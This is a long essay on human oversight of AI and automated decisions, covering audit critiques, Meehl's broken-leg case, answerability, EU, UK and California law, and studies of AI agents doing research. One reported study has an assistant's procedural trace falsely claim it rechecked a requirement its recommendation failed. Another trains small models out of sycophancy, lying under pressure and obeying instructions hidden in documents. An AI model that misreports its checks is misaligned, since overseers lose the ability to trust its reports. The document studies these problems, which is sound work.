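Lavinda tried this on ChatGPT in July 2026 with a student experiment that makes adipic acid from cyclohexene. She wrote one correct set of results and five that each contained a deliberate error. ChatGPT identified three of the five errors when she asked for an ordinary evaluation. It identified the other two after she wrote that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong, without saying what.

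One of the missed errors changed 2.75 millilitres of cyclohexene to 2.75 litres, about a thousand times too much for a teaching laboratory. ChatGPT used the figure without questioning it and concluded that another ingredient must have run out first. It reported a yield of 51.2% and praised the product's purity. Even after identifying the unit error, it still gave 51.2%, although the correct figure was about 55.5%. A reviewer who checked only whether the AI had identified the error would have approved a wrong answer. Review can also cast doubt on correct results. The teaching assistant's unexplained doubt about the correct set led ChatGPT to raise speculative concerns about it.

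The trial is small, with one conversation for each case and one person, Lavinda herself, scoring the answers. It tested no human overseers, so it can't show that people supervise better with the procedure than without it. The steps also rely on judgement at several points, since someone has to choose a realistic error and decide which answers are acceptable. Conservation of mass helps with that decision in chemistry, but the clinic has no similar rule for judging whether a message sounds kind.

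### Paperwork that replaces the work

Critics of procedural oversight accept that people are inconsistent, but argue that procedures can damage the work they are supposed to protect.

Michael Power, an accounting scholar, described one way this happens in *The Audit Society* (1997). Inspectors can't examine everything an organisation does, so they examine its own system of controls. They may ask a hospital whether it has a procedure for reviewing complaints and whether it keeps the forms. The hospital learns to produce what inspectors can check. Sometimes a few staff handle the paperwork while everyone else carries on as before, and the audit becomes a ritual that reassures people but gives them little information. In other places the paperwork comes to dominate the work and changes how it is done. When a scandal reveals that an audit has failed, people usually demand more auditing.

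Power drew on the growth of auditing in British public services and companies, and stressed how little anyone knew about whether it worked. That lack of evidence weakens the case for audits, but it also makes it hard to prove that they are mostly ritual. Levy's evidence from operating theatres is more direct, since the forms were complete but most of the checks never happened. Reviewers of AI output could also complete the paperwork without doing the checks. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends testing whether oversight is real by checking how often reviewers reject or correct output, their reasons and the time they take. It also recommends examining individual cases, because frequent corrections are not necessarily good ones.

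The philosopher Onora O'Neill was more concerned about good professionals. In her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, she argued that officials choose performance indicators because they are easy to measure and control. Professionals then answer to the officials and have less time for the people they serve. Her examples include lecturers who publish too early to improve a department's rating and schools that favour subjects where top grades are easier to get. Like MacIntyre's corrupting institutions, these controls can reward people for neglecting what their profession is for.

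O'Neill offered examples rather than measurements. Bevan and Hood (2006) later examined targets in England's health service, including one that nobody should spend more than four hours in an emergency department. The share of patients who stayed longer fell from 23% in 2002 to about 5% in early 2004. But some patients had to wait outside in ambulances, because the clock started only when they came in. This is Goodhart's law again, though many patients did get seen sooner. O'Neill still wanted professionals to be accountable, by explaining their work to people with enough time and experience to judge it.

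The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen thinks a measure can change what people want. In *Value Capture* (2024), he describes people who start with rich, unsettled values, meet a simplified version of them such as a score or ranking, and then let it dominate their decisions. For example, someone takes up walking for their health, buys a step counter, and ends up caring about steps. This can happen without anyone cheating. Nguyen draws on interviews by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder about rankings of American law schools. Applicants who might once have asked what kind of legal education they wanted could instead rely on the rankings. The interviews show how thoroughly people used rankings in their reasoning, but not what they would have valued without them.

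In *Transparency Is Surveillance* (2022), Nguyen considers experts who must justify themselves to outsiders, even though their real reasons may make sense only to someone with their training. They can invent reasons that outsiders will accept, which is dishonest but doesn't change their decisions, or they can limit themselves to decisions that outsiders can understand. Suppose the clinic's reviewer has a strong sense that a message will alarm kidney patients, but the form for delaying a release lists only "failed test" and "security risk". The reviewer can tick a false reason or let the message go. Because scrutiny also exposes bias and corruption, Nguyen thinks the loss of expertise is sometimes worth accepting.

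American bail decisions provide some evidence that experts adjust to an audience. Judges decide which defendants to release before trial, often with an algorithm's recommendation. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and rates of misconduct before trial hardly changed. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. A recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright suggests that such a recommendation reduces judges' liability for mistakes. Both studies measured decisions rather than motives, so their findings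 are consistent with Nguyen's account but don't confirm it.

### The broken leg

Meehl himself described a case in which a person should overrule a formula. The formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night. Then someone learns that the professor has just broken a leg and is immobilised in a hip cast. The formula omits broken legs because they are rare, but anyone who knows about this one should ignore the prediction.

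Defenders of judgement can fairly add that unusual facts are common as a group, even if each is rare. Examples include the snow that closes the clinic and the ambulance at the gate of a park that bans vehicles. Grove and Meehl accept this, but argue that experts make exceptions too often. When an expert and a formula agree, they are right or wrong together, so if experts were usually right when they disagreed with the formula, they would beat it overall. In the studies they don't, so most of their departures from the formula must be mistakes.

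An example with invented numbers shows what this argument does not settle. A formula is right in 70 of 100 cases, and a reviewer departs from it in 20. The reviewer is right in all four of the departures that involve real broken legs, but in only five of the other 16, where the reviewer has just weighed the usual facts differently.

| Policy | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always follow the formula | 70 |
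| Let the reviewer depart from it in all 20 cases | 68 |
| Forbid only the four broken-leg exceptions | 64 |
| Allow only the four broken-leg exceptions | 74 |

Grove and Meehl recognised that a reviewer who does worse than the formula overall may still know something valuable, and they suggested that experts might learn to overrule a formula only in clear-cut cases. The hip cast is clear-cut because anyone can see it and everyone knows what it prevents. A parole officer's feeling that a prisoner has changed lacks both advantages. In 1996, Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated good exceptions from ordinary disagreements.

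*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) has since provided a partial answer by examining bail judges in one American city who could override an algorithm. The study required new statistical methods because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. It found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. A ban on overrides would prevent many mistakes but waste what those few judges know. An employer could instead track how each reviewer's exceptions turn out, though only where the work has an outcome to track.

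The broken-leg example gives both sides a reason to want a procedure that allows exceptions. Meehl's followers would keep the exceptions narrow, while Fuller, who thought that even easy cases depend on a rule's purpose, would make them broader. How narrow they should be depends on how often reviewers are right when they make an exception, which an organisation can sometimes measure.

### When AI overseers read about the steps

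A procedure usually leaves a record, which can affect whoever checks the work next. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied *procedural traces*, written accounts of the steps an AI claims to have taken. These accounts may not match what the AI did, and a reviewer who reads "I verified every requirement" may stop looking for errors.

Five AI models judged an assistant's restaurant recommendations in 19 tasks. In one task, the user wanted a French restaurant in Nashville with good food, good service and low prices. The assistant recommended either a place that met all three requirements or one that was too expensive. Each model saw customer reviews that included evidence of any error, and had to accept or reject the recommendation. Only the assistant's trace and the labels on the reviews varied. Recommendations came with no trace, a short one, or a long one describing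 a check of every requirement. In the longest traces for bad recommendations, the assistant falsely claimed to have rechecked the requirement that the restaurant failed.

The models still caught nearly all the errors. But when the reviews did not say which restaurant they described, the share of correct recommendations that the models rejected rose from 39% with no trace to 60% with a detailed trace. Most of the increase came from three of the five models, while the other two, both made by Anthropic, changed much less. The worst affected model went from 58% to 96%, and was about as confident when it rejected a correct recommendation as when it accepted one.

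About 60% of the wrong rejections cited the missing restaurant names. Adding the names eliminated that complaint and reduced wrong rejections, but the same three models still rejected more correct work as the traces grew more detailed. They sometimes treated a claim as false when no review confirmed it. Chen and colleagues conclude that the traces made the models stricter about accepting work, but no worse at telling good work from bad. They calculate that the detailed traces would be worth having only if a missed error did about 15 times as much harm as a wrong rejection.

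The experiment tested only models, and people might respond to a long account by trusting it more. It also kept the evidence of every error in view, so it can't show whether a trace would hide a fault that was harder to find. It does show that a record of careful steps can change an AI reviewer's verdict when the work and the evidence stay the same. An organisation that puts AI reviewers between its agents and its staff should therefore test those reviewers on correct work too, as Lavinda recommends.

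### Prompting judgement or replacing it

The surgical checklist contains two kinds of item. Some, such as confirming the patient's identity, have a right answer that the team can look up. Others, such as describing any critical or unexpected steps, require the surgeon to think about this patient and tell the team. If a hospital replaced that description with a box marked "risks discussed", the team could complete the checklist without discussing any risks.

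Designers of AI oversight face the same choice. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) asks them to specify whether overseers decide by predefined rules or human judgement, and to have the reasons recorded. The clinic's release form could require the reviewer to state only whether the tests passed, or also which patients the new version might harm and how the reviewer found out. Only the second form needs someone who has judgement and understands the clinic, although a careless reviewer could copy last week's answer into it. In *Beyond Procedural Compliance*, Xie and Cullen (2025) argue that oversight depends on a capacity for reflection and ethical judgement that education has to develop, though their argument is theoretical and they present no data.

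Procedures can also protect the time reviewers need for judgement. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, proposes limiting how much work reaches patent examiners and other reviewers by counting features of each submission, so that nobody has to assess its content to set the limit. Examiners would still judge the submissions they receive. The proposal is theoretical, and its estimates depend on assumed growth rates.

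A procedure is also less likely to replace judgement if its users can change it. The World Health Organization invited hospitals, on the checklist itself, to add to it and adapt it to local practice. But if every reviewer could alter the steps mid-case, the inconsistency that Meehl and Kahneman worried about would return. The clinic can avoid this by having reviewers follow the steps, write down the reason for any exception, and meet later to decide whether to change the steps. After the snow, they might add a step to check whether the clinic will be open, so that next winter's reminders don't depend on somebody thinking of it.

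## Decisions that need a person who can answer for them

Even if software could follow the clinic's review procedure as accurately as the clinic's best reviewer, some people would object to removing the reviewer, because patients can't hold software to account. On this view, a human role also provides *answerability*, meaning that people can demand the reasons for a decision from someone with the authority to change it or make amends.

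Three arguments support this view, and they don't all imply the same role. The first is that people affected by a decision have a right to reasons from someone who can change it. The second is that someone must bear responsibility for it. The third, from the philosopher Ruth Chang, is that in some choices the facts favour no option and someone has to commit to one.

A loan refusal tests these arguments better than a text message, because more depends on it and several laws cover it. For example, a nurse applies for a loan to replace the car she drives to work. The lender's software rejects her application because her income halved for five months last year. She was on parental leave then, and has since returned to full pay.

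### Reasons from someone who can change the decision

The nurse wants to know why the lender refused her and to tell someone about the leave. Even if the software makes fewer mistakes than a loan officer, she can't correct its mistake about her until she knows what it was. An explanation alone won't get her the loan either, because a call-centre worker who can only read out "unstable income" can't change the decision.

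In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what such an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer had a right to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used, and that a complex formula would not be enough.

People also care about being heard, whatever the outcome. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler reported interviews with Chicago residents about their dealings with the police and courts. Their view of these authorities depended heavily on whether they thought the procedure had been fair, including whether they had a chance to state their case. But those authorities were human, so we can't tell from the interviews whether people would accept a fair hearing from a machine.

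Software could tell the nurse that her loan was refused because her income fell, ask what happened, read a letter from her employer and approve the loan. If it did this reliably, she might get her car sooner than through a human appeals team.

But she might object to the rule itself, because it penalises parents. The software can record that objection, but someone with authority over lending policy has to answer it, unless the lender has given the software that authority. The right to reasons is therefore a stronger argument for having a person who can change the lender's standards than for having one who rechecks every score.

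### Someone to hold responsible

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a *responsibility gap*. When a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, its maker can't fully predict what it will do and its operator can't fully control it, so it may seem unfair to blame either. One response is to require a person to take responsibility for each decision.

Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Federation of Labor Unions, raised the same concern in a press release from the California Senate. She complained that employers were destroying livelihoods with AI and "taking no responsibility" for the decisions. She wanted a human to review any machine decision that affects a worker's job or pay.

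Responsibility can mean compensating people, taking blame, or explaining and defending a decision. A law can make a lender compensate an applicant it wrongly refused, even if no employee saw the application. Blame requires a person, at least for now, because punishing software achieves little, but people deserve blame only if they could have known better and acted differently. Explaining and defending a decision requires someone who understands it.

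A lender could buy insurance to cover the compensation and name a junior employee to take the blame. The nurse would still have no explanation, so people who demand that "someone must be responsible" need to specify which kind of responsibility they mean.

### When neither option is better

Chang's argument begins with choices people make about their own lives. In a 2014 talk, she imagined someone choosing between careers as an investment banker and a graphic artist. Neither career seems better overall. If the two were equal, a small improvement to one should make it the better choice. But the bank could add $500 a month to the salary and the choice might be just as hard, so the careers were not equal to begin with.

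In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), Chang argues that such options can still be compared, using Mozart and Michelangelo as her example. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, her name for a hopeless artist. One can imagine a series of artists from Talentlessi up to Michelangelo, each slightly better than the last. It would be strange if one small step made comparison with Mozart impossible, so Chang concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable too. She calls options *on a par* when they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equal.

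When options are on a par, more information won't show that one is better. Chang thinks people can still commit to one, and that committing gives them a new reason to choose it. In *Human in the Loop!* (2024), she argues that AI designers should bring people in for these hard choices.

A lender may face such a decision when it sets its policy on risky applicants. A strict policy protects some people from debts they can't repay, while a generous one gives others a chance to get to a better job. Good statistics can show how many people will fall into each group, but not how much hardship to accept in exchange for those chances.

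The philosopher John Broome disputes that parity exists. He thinks it is merely vague whether one of the careers is better, as it can be vague whether a man with thinning hair is bald. This makes little practical difference to the lender, because the facts would still not settle its policy.

A more serious problem is that when two options are on a par, software can pick either without making a mistake, so it's unclear why a person should choose. Chang distinguishes committing to an option from drifting into it. That distinction matters to the would-be artist, who has to live the life they choose, but it matters less when a loan officer commits to a decision and the nurse has to live with it.

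If every loan officer committed to a different balance of risk and opportunity, identical applicants would get different answers, which Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein would call noise. Chang's argument therefore supports having people with the authority to bind the lender choose the policy and explain it publicly. It gives little support to letting each officer decide the balance again for each applicant.

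### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a test of whether people really control an automated system. They were responding mainly to a debate about autonomous weapons, where many people demanded "meaningful human control" without agreeing on what the phrase meant. A soldier who fires whenever a light comes on is in the loop, but has little control over whom the weapon kills.

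They set two conditions:

- *Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation.
- *Tracing* requires at least one person in the system's design or use to understand what it can do and to recognise their own moral responsibility for its effects.

The lender looks at income because it shouldn't lend to people who can't repay. The nurse is back on full pay and can repay, but the software responds only to last year's fall in income. The refusal therefore fails the tracking condition, even if the software is usually right. The lender could fix this by adding parental leave to the data, or by having an officer read the nurse's letter and overrule the score. Tracking applies to the whole arrangement of people and software, so it doesn't always require a person to examine the case.

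The officer who signs the refusal doesn't meet the tracing condition if they see only a red score, don't know what produced it, and have a manager who discourages exceptions. The lender's head of credit risk might meet it, if they know that the score treats parental leave like a lost job and accept that they must answer for the refusals that follow. But if the lender bought the score from an agency, the agency may believe that the lender makes the decisions, while the lender believes that the score determines them. In that case, it's possible that nobody meets the condition.

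A system can meet one condition without the other. The software might take account of every relevant reason even though no one at the lender understands how. Or a director might understand a crude score perfectly and accept full responsibility for it. The nurse would then know whom to blame but would still have no car.

The tracking condition depends on which reasons count as relevant. Software that serves only the lender's profits responds well to the reasons its owners have, but perhaps not to the moral reasons they ought to have. Someone has to decide what those moral reasons are before anyone can use the test. This work is open-ended, and most of it happens before the nurse applies.

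### What Europe's laws require

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) connects the article with an €825 million fine for Uber.

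Under Article 22, a person can either take part in a decision or intervene after it. If someone takes a real part in the decision, it isn't *solely* automated and the article doesn't apply. If the decision is fully automated under the exceptions for contracts or consent, the applicant can ask for human intervention afterwards, give their view and contest the decision. Only the person who intervenes afterwards has to respond to the applicant.

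A lender might be tempted to get around the word "solely" by hiring someone to sign whatever the software recommends. The article doesn't say how much human involvement is enough, but official guidance does. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), summarised this guidance in a blog post while the UK still followed the EU rules. Under this guidance, reviewers must not routinely apply the recommendation, and they need the "authority and competence" to reject it. Another ICO post quotes EU guidance that calls for reviews after the decision to be thorough and done by someone who can change the outcome. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) adds that if reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't show that they assessed its output, their decisions may legally count as solely automated.

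The Court of Justice dealt with a different loophole in its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a loan applicant whom a bank then refused. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and the bank made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have lost protection, because the bank couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA denied making any decision. An officer's signature on the nurse's refusal would therefore not be enough to take an agency's score outside Article 22.

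The EU's AI Act gives more detail about what a human overseer must be able to do. Article 14 applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, which include many used for credit scoring, hiring and dismissal. Developers must design each system so that overseers can understand its abilities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, reject or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

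These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Even once they apply, an overseer who could reverse a decision might never do so.

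### The UK's right to challenge

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK's version of Article 22, with effect from 5 February 2026. The ICO, quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, describes this as a change from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards. A British lender can now usually let software refuse the nurse on its own, unless the decision relies on sensitive data such as health records. The lender must give her information about the decision, let her make representations and contest it, and have a person intervene if she asks.

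A decision still counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", but the Act doesn't define that phrase. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision came from profiling, the automated analysis of someone's characteristics. A minister can make regulations about which cases count. The Act has a weaker test for the intelligence services, under which a decision is entirely automated only if no human has an *opportunity* to accept, reject or influence it. A decision would therefore not count as entirely automated if an officer could object to it but approves everything unread.

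For everyone else, the test in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* is whether a person can really influence the decision before it takes effect, with the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. When the ICO studied recruitment, most employers said their software only supported human decisions, but the evidence indicated that they were using it to make solely automated ones. If employers misjudge this so often, it seems risky to let organisations decide for themselves whether their human involvement is meaningful.

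More detailed rules may follow. The ICO's code of practice is unlikely to take effect until 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still described its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

### California's reviewers

California's privacy rules come closest to defining substantive oversight. Their definition, reproduced by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), requires a reviewer to know how to interpret and use the technology's output, to analyse that output and any other relevant information, and to have the authority to make or change the decision. The requirements for businesses using this technology start on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *California Governor Vetoes Bill That Would Have Required Employers To Provide Notice*.

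Another law firm, Littler, points out that the rules on automated decisions don't apply to a business whose reviewers meet this standard. This gives employers an incentive to give reviewers real authority, or merely to claim that they have. Littler adds that proper review may be impractical when software ranks thousands of applicants for a few jobs.

A separate California law, SB 947, covers discipline and dismissal. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. In October 2025 he had vetoed a broader bill, which he thought would burden businesses that used even the most innocuous tools. That bill also covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*.

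The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) forbids employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on it *primarily*, a human reviewer must corroborate the decision, using the data behind the system's output or other evidence, such as personnel files and witness interviews. If the reviewer finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use it for the decision.

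The reviewer can therefore stop the employer from using the output, but the law doesn't give the reviewer power over the decision, and the employer might still dismiss the worker on other evidence. The law also doesn't require the reviewer to know how the system works. Because the reviewer may rely on the system's own data, they could check a misleading score against the misleading records that produced it.

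Workers must get a notice saying that a human corroborated the output and naming a contact for more information. This contact needn't be the reviewer or have any power to change the outcome. The labour commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, and the penalty is $500 per violation. The successive bill digests in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators removed a provision allowing workers to sue for damages themselves. The final law makes employers answerable mainly to officials. But once someone shows that an automated system was involved, the employer has to prove that it obeyed the law or didn't rely primarily on the system.

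The table compares what the laws and their official guidance say about the reviewer.

| Rule | Knowledge | Time | Other information | Power to overrule | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | In guidance | Not stated | In guidance | In guidance | Since May 2018 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes | Not stated | Not stated | Yes | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | In guidance | Not stated | Not in the Act | In guidance | Since February 2026 |
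| California privacy rules | Yes | Not stated | Yes | Yes | From January 2027 |
| California SB 947 | No | Not stated | Optional | Only over use of the output | From July 2027 |

None of these rules sets a minimum time for a review. A regulator could argue that a thorough assessment is impossible in ten seconds, or that the "support" the AI Act requires includes enough time. But a lender that gives a well-trained officer full authority and 400 files a day can say it has met most of the written requirements.

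### Blame without control

A human role can also protect the organisation more than the people affected by its decisions. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares some operators of automated systems to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. A *moral crumple zone* instead protects the technology and the company behind it by directing blame at the nearest human, who may have had little control.

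One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Early accounts stressed the operators' errors, but the design of the control room had made those errors much easier to make.

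A later death in Arizona is a less clear-cut example of the same problem. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road. Investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber's safety culture and its failure to guard against inattention in people who watch automated systems. Prosecutors did not charge the company, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She was partly to blame because she could have watched the road, but Uber had designed a job that consisted mostly of waiting and assigned one person to do it alone.

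The loan officer who signs red scores could be in a similar position. If a newspaper discovers that the lender has been refusing parents, the lender can point to the officer's signatures. Elish's cases show that putting a person in the process can make responsibility less clear, even though the usual reason for doing so is to make it clearer. She chose the cases to explain an idea, so they don't prove that this usually happens.

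This objection is strongest against the demand for someone to blame. It is weaker against the nurse's claim to be given reasons by someone who can change the decision, because a person without control can't satisfy that claim. The tracing condition also guards against crumple zones if investigators apply it to senior staff and designers as well as to whoever signed. SB 947 sensibly penalizes the employer, not the reviewer, though the employer could still discipline the reviewer.

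### Putting the institution under review

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms used by governments. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and some require human involvement to be meaningful. Green found two flaws. First, research suggests that people mostly can't provide the required oversight. Second, the policies therefore give false reassurance, which helps governments justify using faulty or controversial algorithms and lets agencies and vendors shift responsibility to front-line staff.

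His alternative, *institutional oversight*, has two stages. First, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. Then the public would review that justification democratically, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if the public approved.

Suppose a council wants software to flag benefit claims for possible fraud. Under most of the policies Green reviewed, it could buy the software and instruct its caseworkers to use their judgement. Under his proposal, it would first have to explain why a prediction is an appropriate reason to investigate someone, and test whether its caseworkers notice when the software is wrong. If they don't, the council can't use their presence as a safeguard.

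The proposal puts the burden of proof on the organisation that wants to automate, which seems right because that organisation usually has the best access to the evidence. It also moves much of the open-ended work earlier, when people can still reject the automation entirely. That fits the conclusion that hard choices about lending belong in the lender's policy.

However, Green's proposal concerns governments. A private lender has no electorate to consult, although a regulator could demand similar evidence. A majority could also approve a system that treats a minority badly. Institutional oversight can prevent many bad decisions, but some will still get through, and a claimant whose council stops her payments needs someone who can explain why and restart them.

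### Whether answerability makes a role open-ended

Having to answer for work doesn't by itself make a role open-ended, because someone else may have set the standard for that work in advance. A cashier has to answer for any money missing from the till, but counting the money is procedural. Someone who witnesses a will may later have to testify about it in court, although the job was to watch a person sign.

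An example in National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* shows how SB 947 could make someone answerable for procedural work. An employer's software examines timecards and identifies a worker as chronically absent. A human reviewer checks the worker's file and finds that the absences were legally protected leave, so the employer can't use the output to punish the worker. The reviewer has prevented a serious injustice, but anyone with the file and a list of protected types of leave could have done the same.

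Now suppose that the leave was unprotected, and that the worker spent those days helping a neighbour after a flood, with a supervisor's informal permission. The reviewer and the law are the same, but the role is now open-ended because the reviewer has to decide whether "chronically absent" is a misleading description of this worker even though the timecards are accurate. The answer may influence how the employer treats the next such case.

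Whether the role is open-ended depends on the kind of question the person must be able to answer. An outsider can check whether the lender calculated the nurse's score correctly. But if she asks why parental leave should count against anyone, the person who replies has to defend the standard or change it. If the lender's appeals staff can correct data but not question the rules, their role is procedural, however senior their titles.

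Chang's argument for answerability is the only one that requires open-ended work in every case, because a person who commits to one of two options on a par has to decide what will count as the better choice. The argument from a right to reasons requires open-ended work only when the complaint is about the standard, and the argument that someone must bear responsibility never requires it.

The need for someone answerable is a reason to keep people in these decisions even if software becomes more accurate. That reason depends partly on institutions, which could change. The law already holds companies responsible for their actions, although they aren't human, and it might one day treat machines similarly. For now, a company's staff have to answer for it, but they may not have examined the decisions they defend. A loan officer who first opened the nurse's file when she rang to complain might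 still give her an excellent defence of the refusal.

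## Whether AI systems can learn the standards of a practice

Patients and loan applicants may need someone to answer for a decision even if software judges better than people do. Many people instead defend open-ended roles by claiming that software judges worse, which evidence can test. Much of that evidence comes from research work, where people often say that good work depends on judgement nobody can write down.

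An experienced member of a practice may have three abilities. They can *meet* its standards, as a mathematician does by writing a paper that a good journal accepts. They can *judge* other people's work by those standards, as a referee does. They can *change* the standards in a way that other practitioners accept, as Rembrandt did with portraits. A person may have one ability without the others. Plenty of good critics can't write a novel, and most competent researchers never alter their field's idea of good research.

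### Two rejected papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research that no automatic check can score. In their method, called a *shadow evaluation*, they give an agent the central question of a finished but unpublished paper and ask the paper's own authors to review what the agent writes. The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have already spent months on the question.

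They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The first paper's question was how far people can control the personas that language models adopt. The second's was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables starts receiving data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, processors for experiments and unrestricted web access.

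The agents handled the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. The authors found that the agents' early hypotheses resembled their own first ideas, but rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

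The main criticism was of the agents' choices. They relied on small, hand-picked or artificial data without a good reason. One planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few ways of reading warning signs from inside the model and, when none worked, concluded that no method could. Both wrote so densely that it was hard to tell what mattered. Both papers also broke a procedural standard, the conference's nine-page limit.

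The agents could send drafts to AI reviewers, including one that saw only the finished paper and a conference review form. That reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it made several of the same criticisms as the authors. For example, it pointed out that six failed measurements don't prove that no measurement would work. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims, but they needed a better experiment.

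The AI reviewer could therefore name many of the faults, but it listed the most serious ones among minor complaints, and the agents treated them all alike. Its overall judgment is hard to assess because both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have reached the same verdicts. The test should also have included a good paper, in line with Lavinda's advice to include a case known to be correct.

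Two papers are too few to show how often agents fail at research. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different tools and found similar faults, but they used the same question. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Nobody gave a human researcher the same six days, so the study doesn't show that a person would have done better. The agents also had to hand in a paper, even if it would have been more sensible to report that they had nothing worth publishing.

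The standard itself is also uncertain. NeurIPS has twice had two committees review the same papers, and they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A single rejection could be bad luck, though scores of 1 and 2 out of 6 are far below what acceptance requires. Some of the core team are also known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent. The team discloses this and has published the reviews so that others can check its interpretation.

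### The same model with a score to raise

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 a different kind of research, training small language models out of ten faults, such as agreeing with a user's false belief, lying under pressure, or obeying instructions hidden in a document. Benchmarks already existed for each fault.

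Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier work, proposed a training method, described it in writing before seeing any results, and trained the model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the result on three to five benchmarks:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

If a model scored 40% before training and 70% afterwards, the method closed half of the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 60%. This stopped the agents from neglecting a difficult benchmark.

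On all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model's score on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to larger models. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety, to propose methods for seven of the faults. Each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven.

That comparison favours the agents. The researchers had one attempt and saw no scores, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored methods. The best of many noisy scores tends to overstate how good the method is. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison as a direct contest.

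Another of their findings is more awkward for people who expect to keep setting directions. They started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. People had already chosen the benchmarks, and their ideas for raising the scores did not measurably improve the results.

| | Kirgis and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
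| Task | Write a paper worthy of a leading conference | Reduce a known fault in a small model |
| Final judge | Authors of the original papers | Benchmarks chosen in advance |
| Feedback along the way | Written AI reviews | A score for every method |
| Time allowed | Six days | Up to 48 hours |
| Outcome | Both papers rejected | Leading method improved the model on all ten faults |

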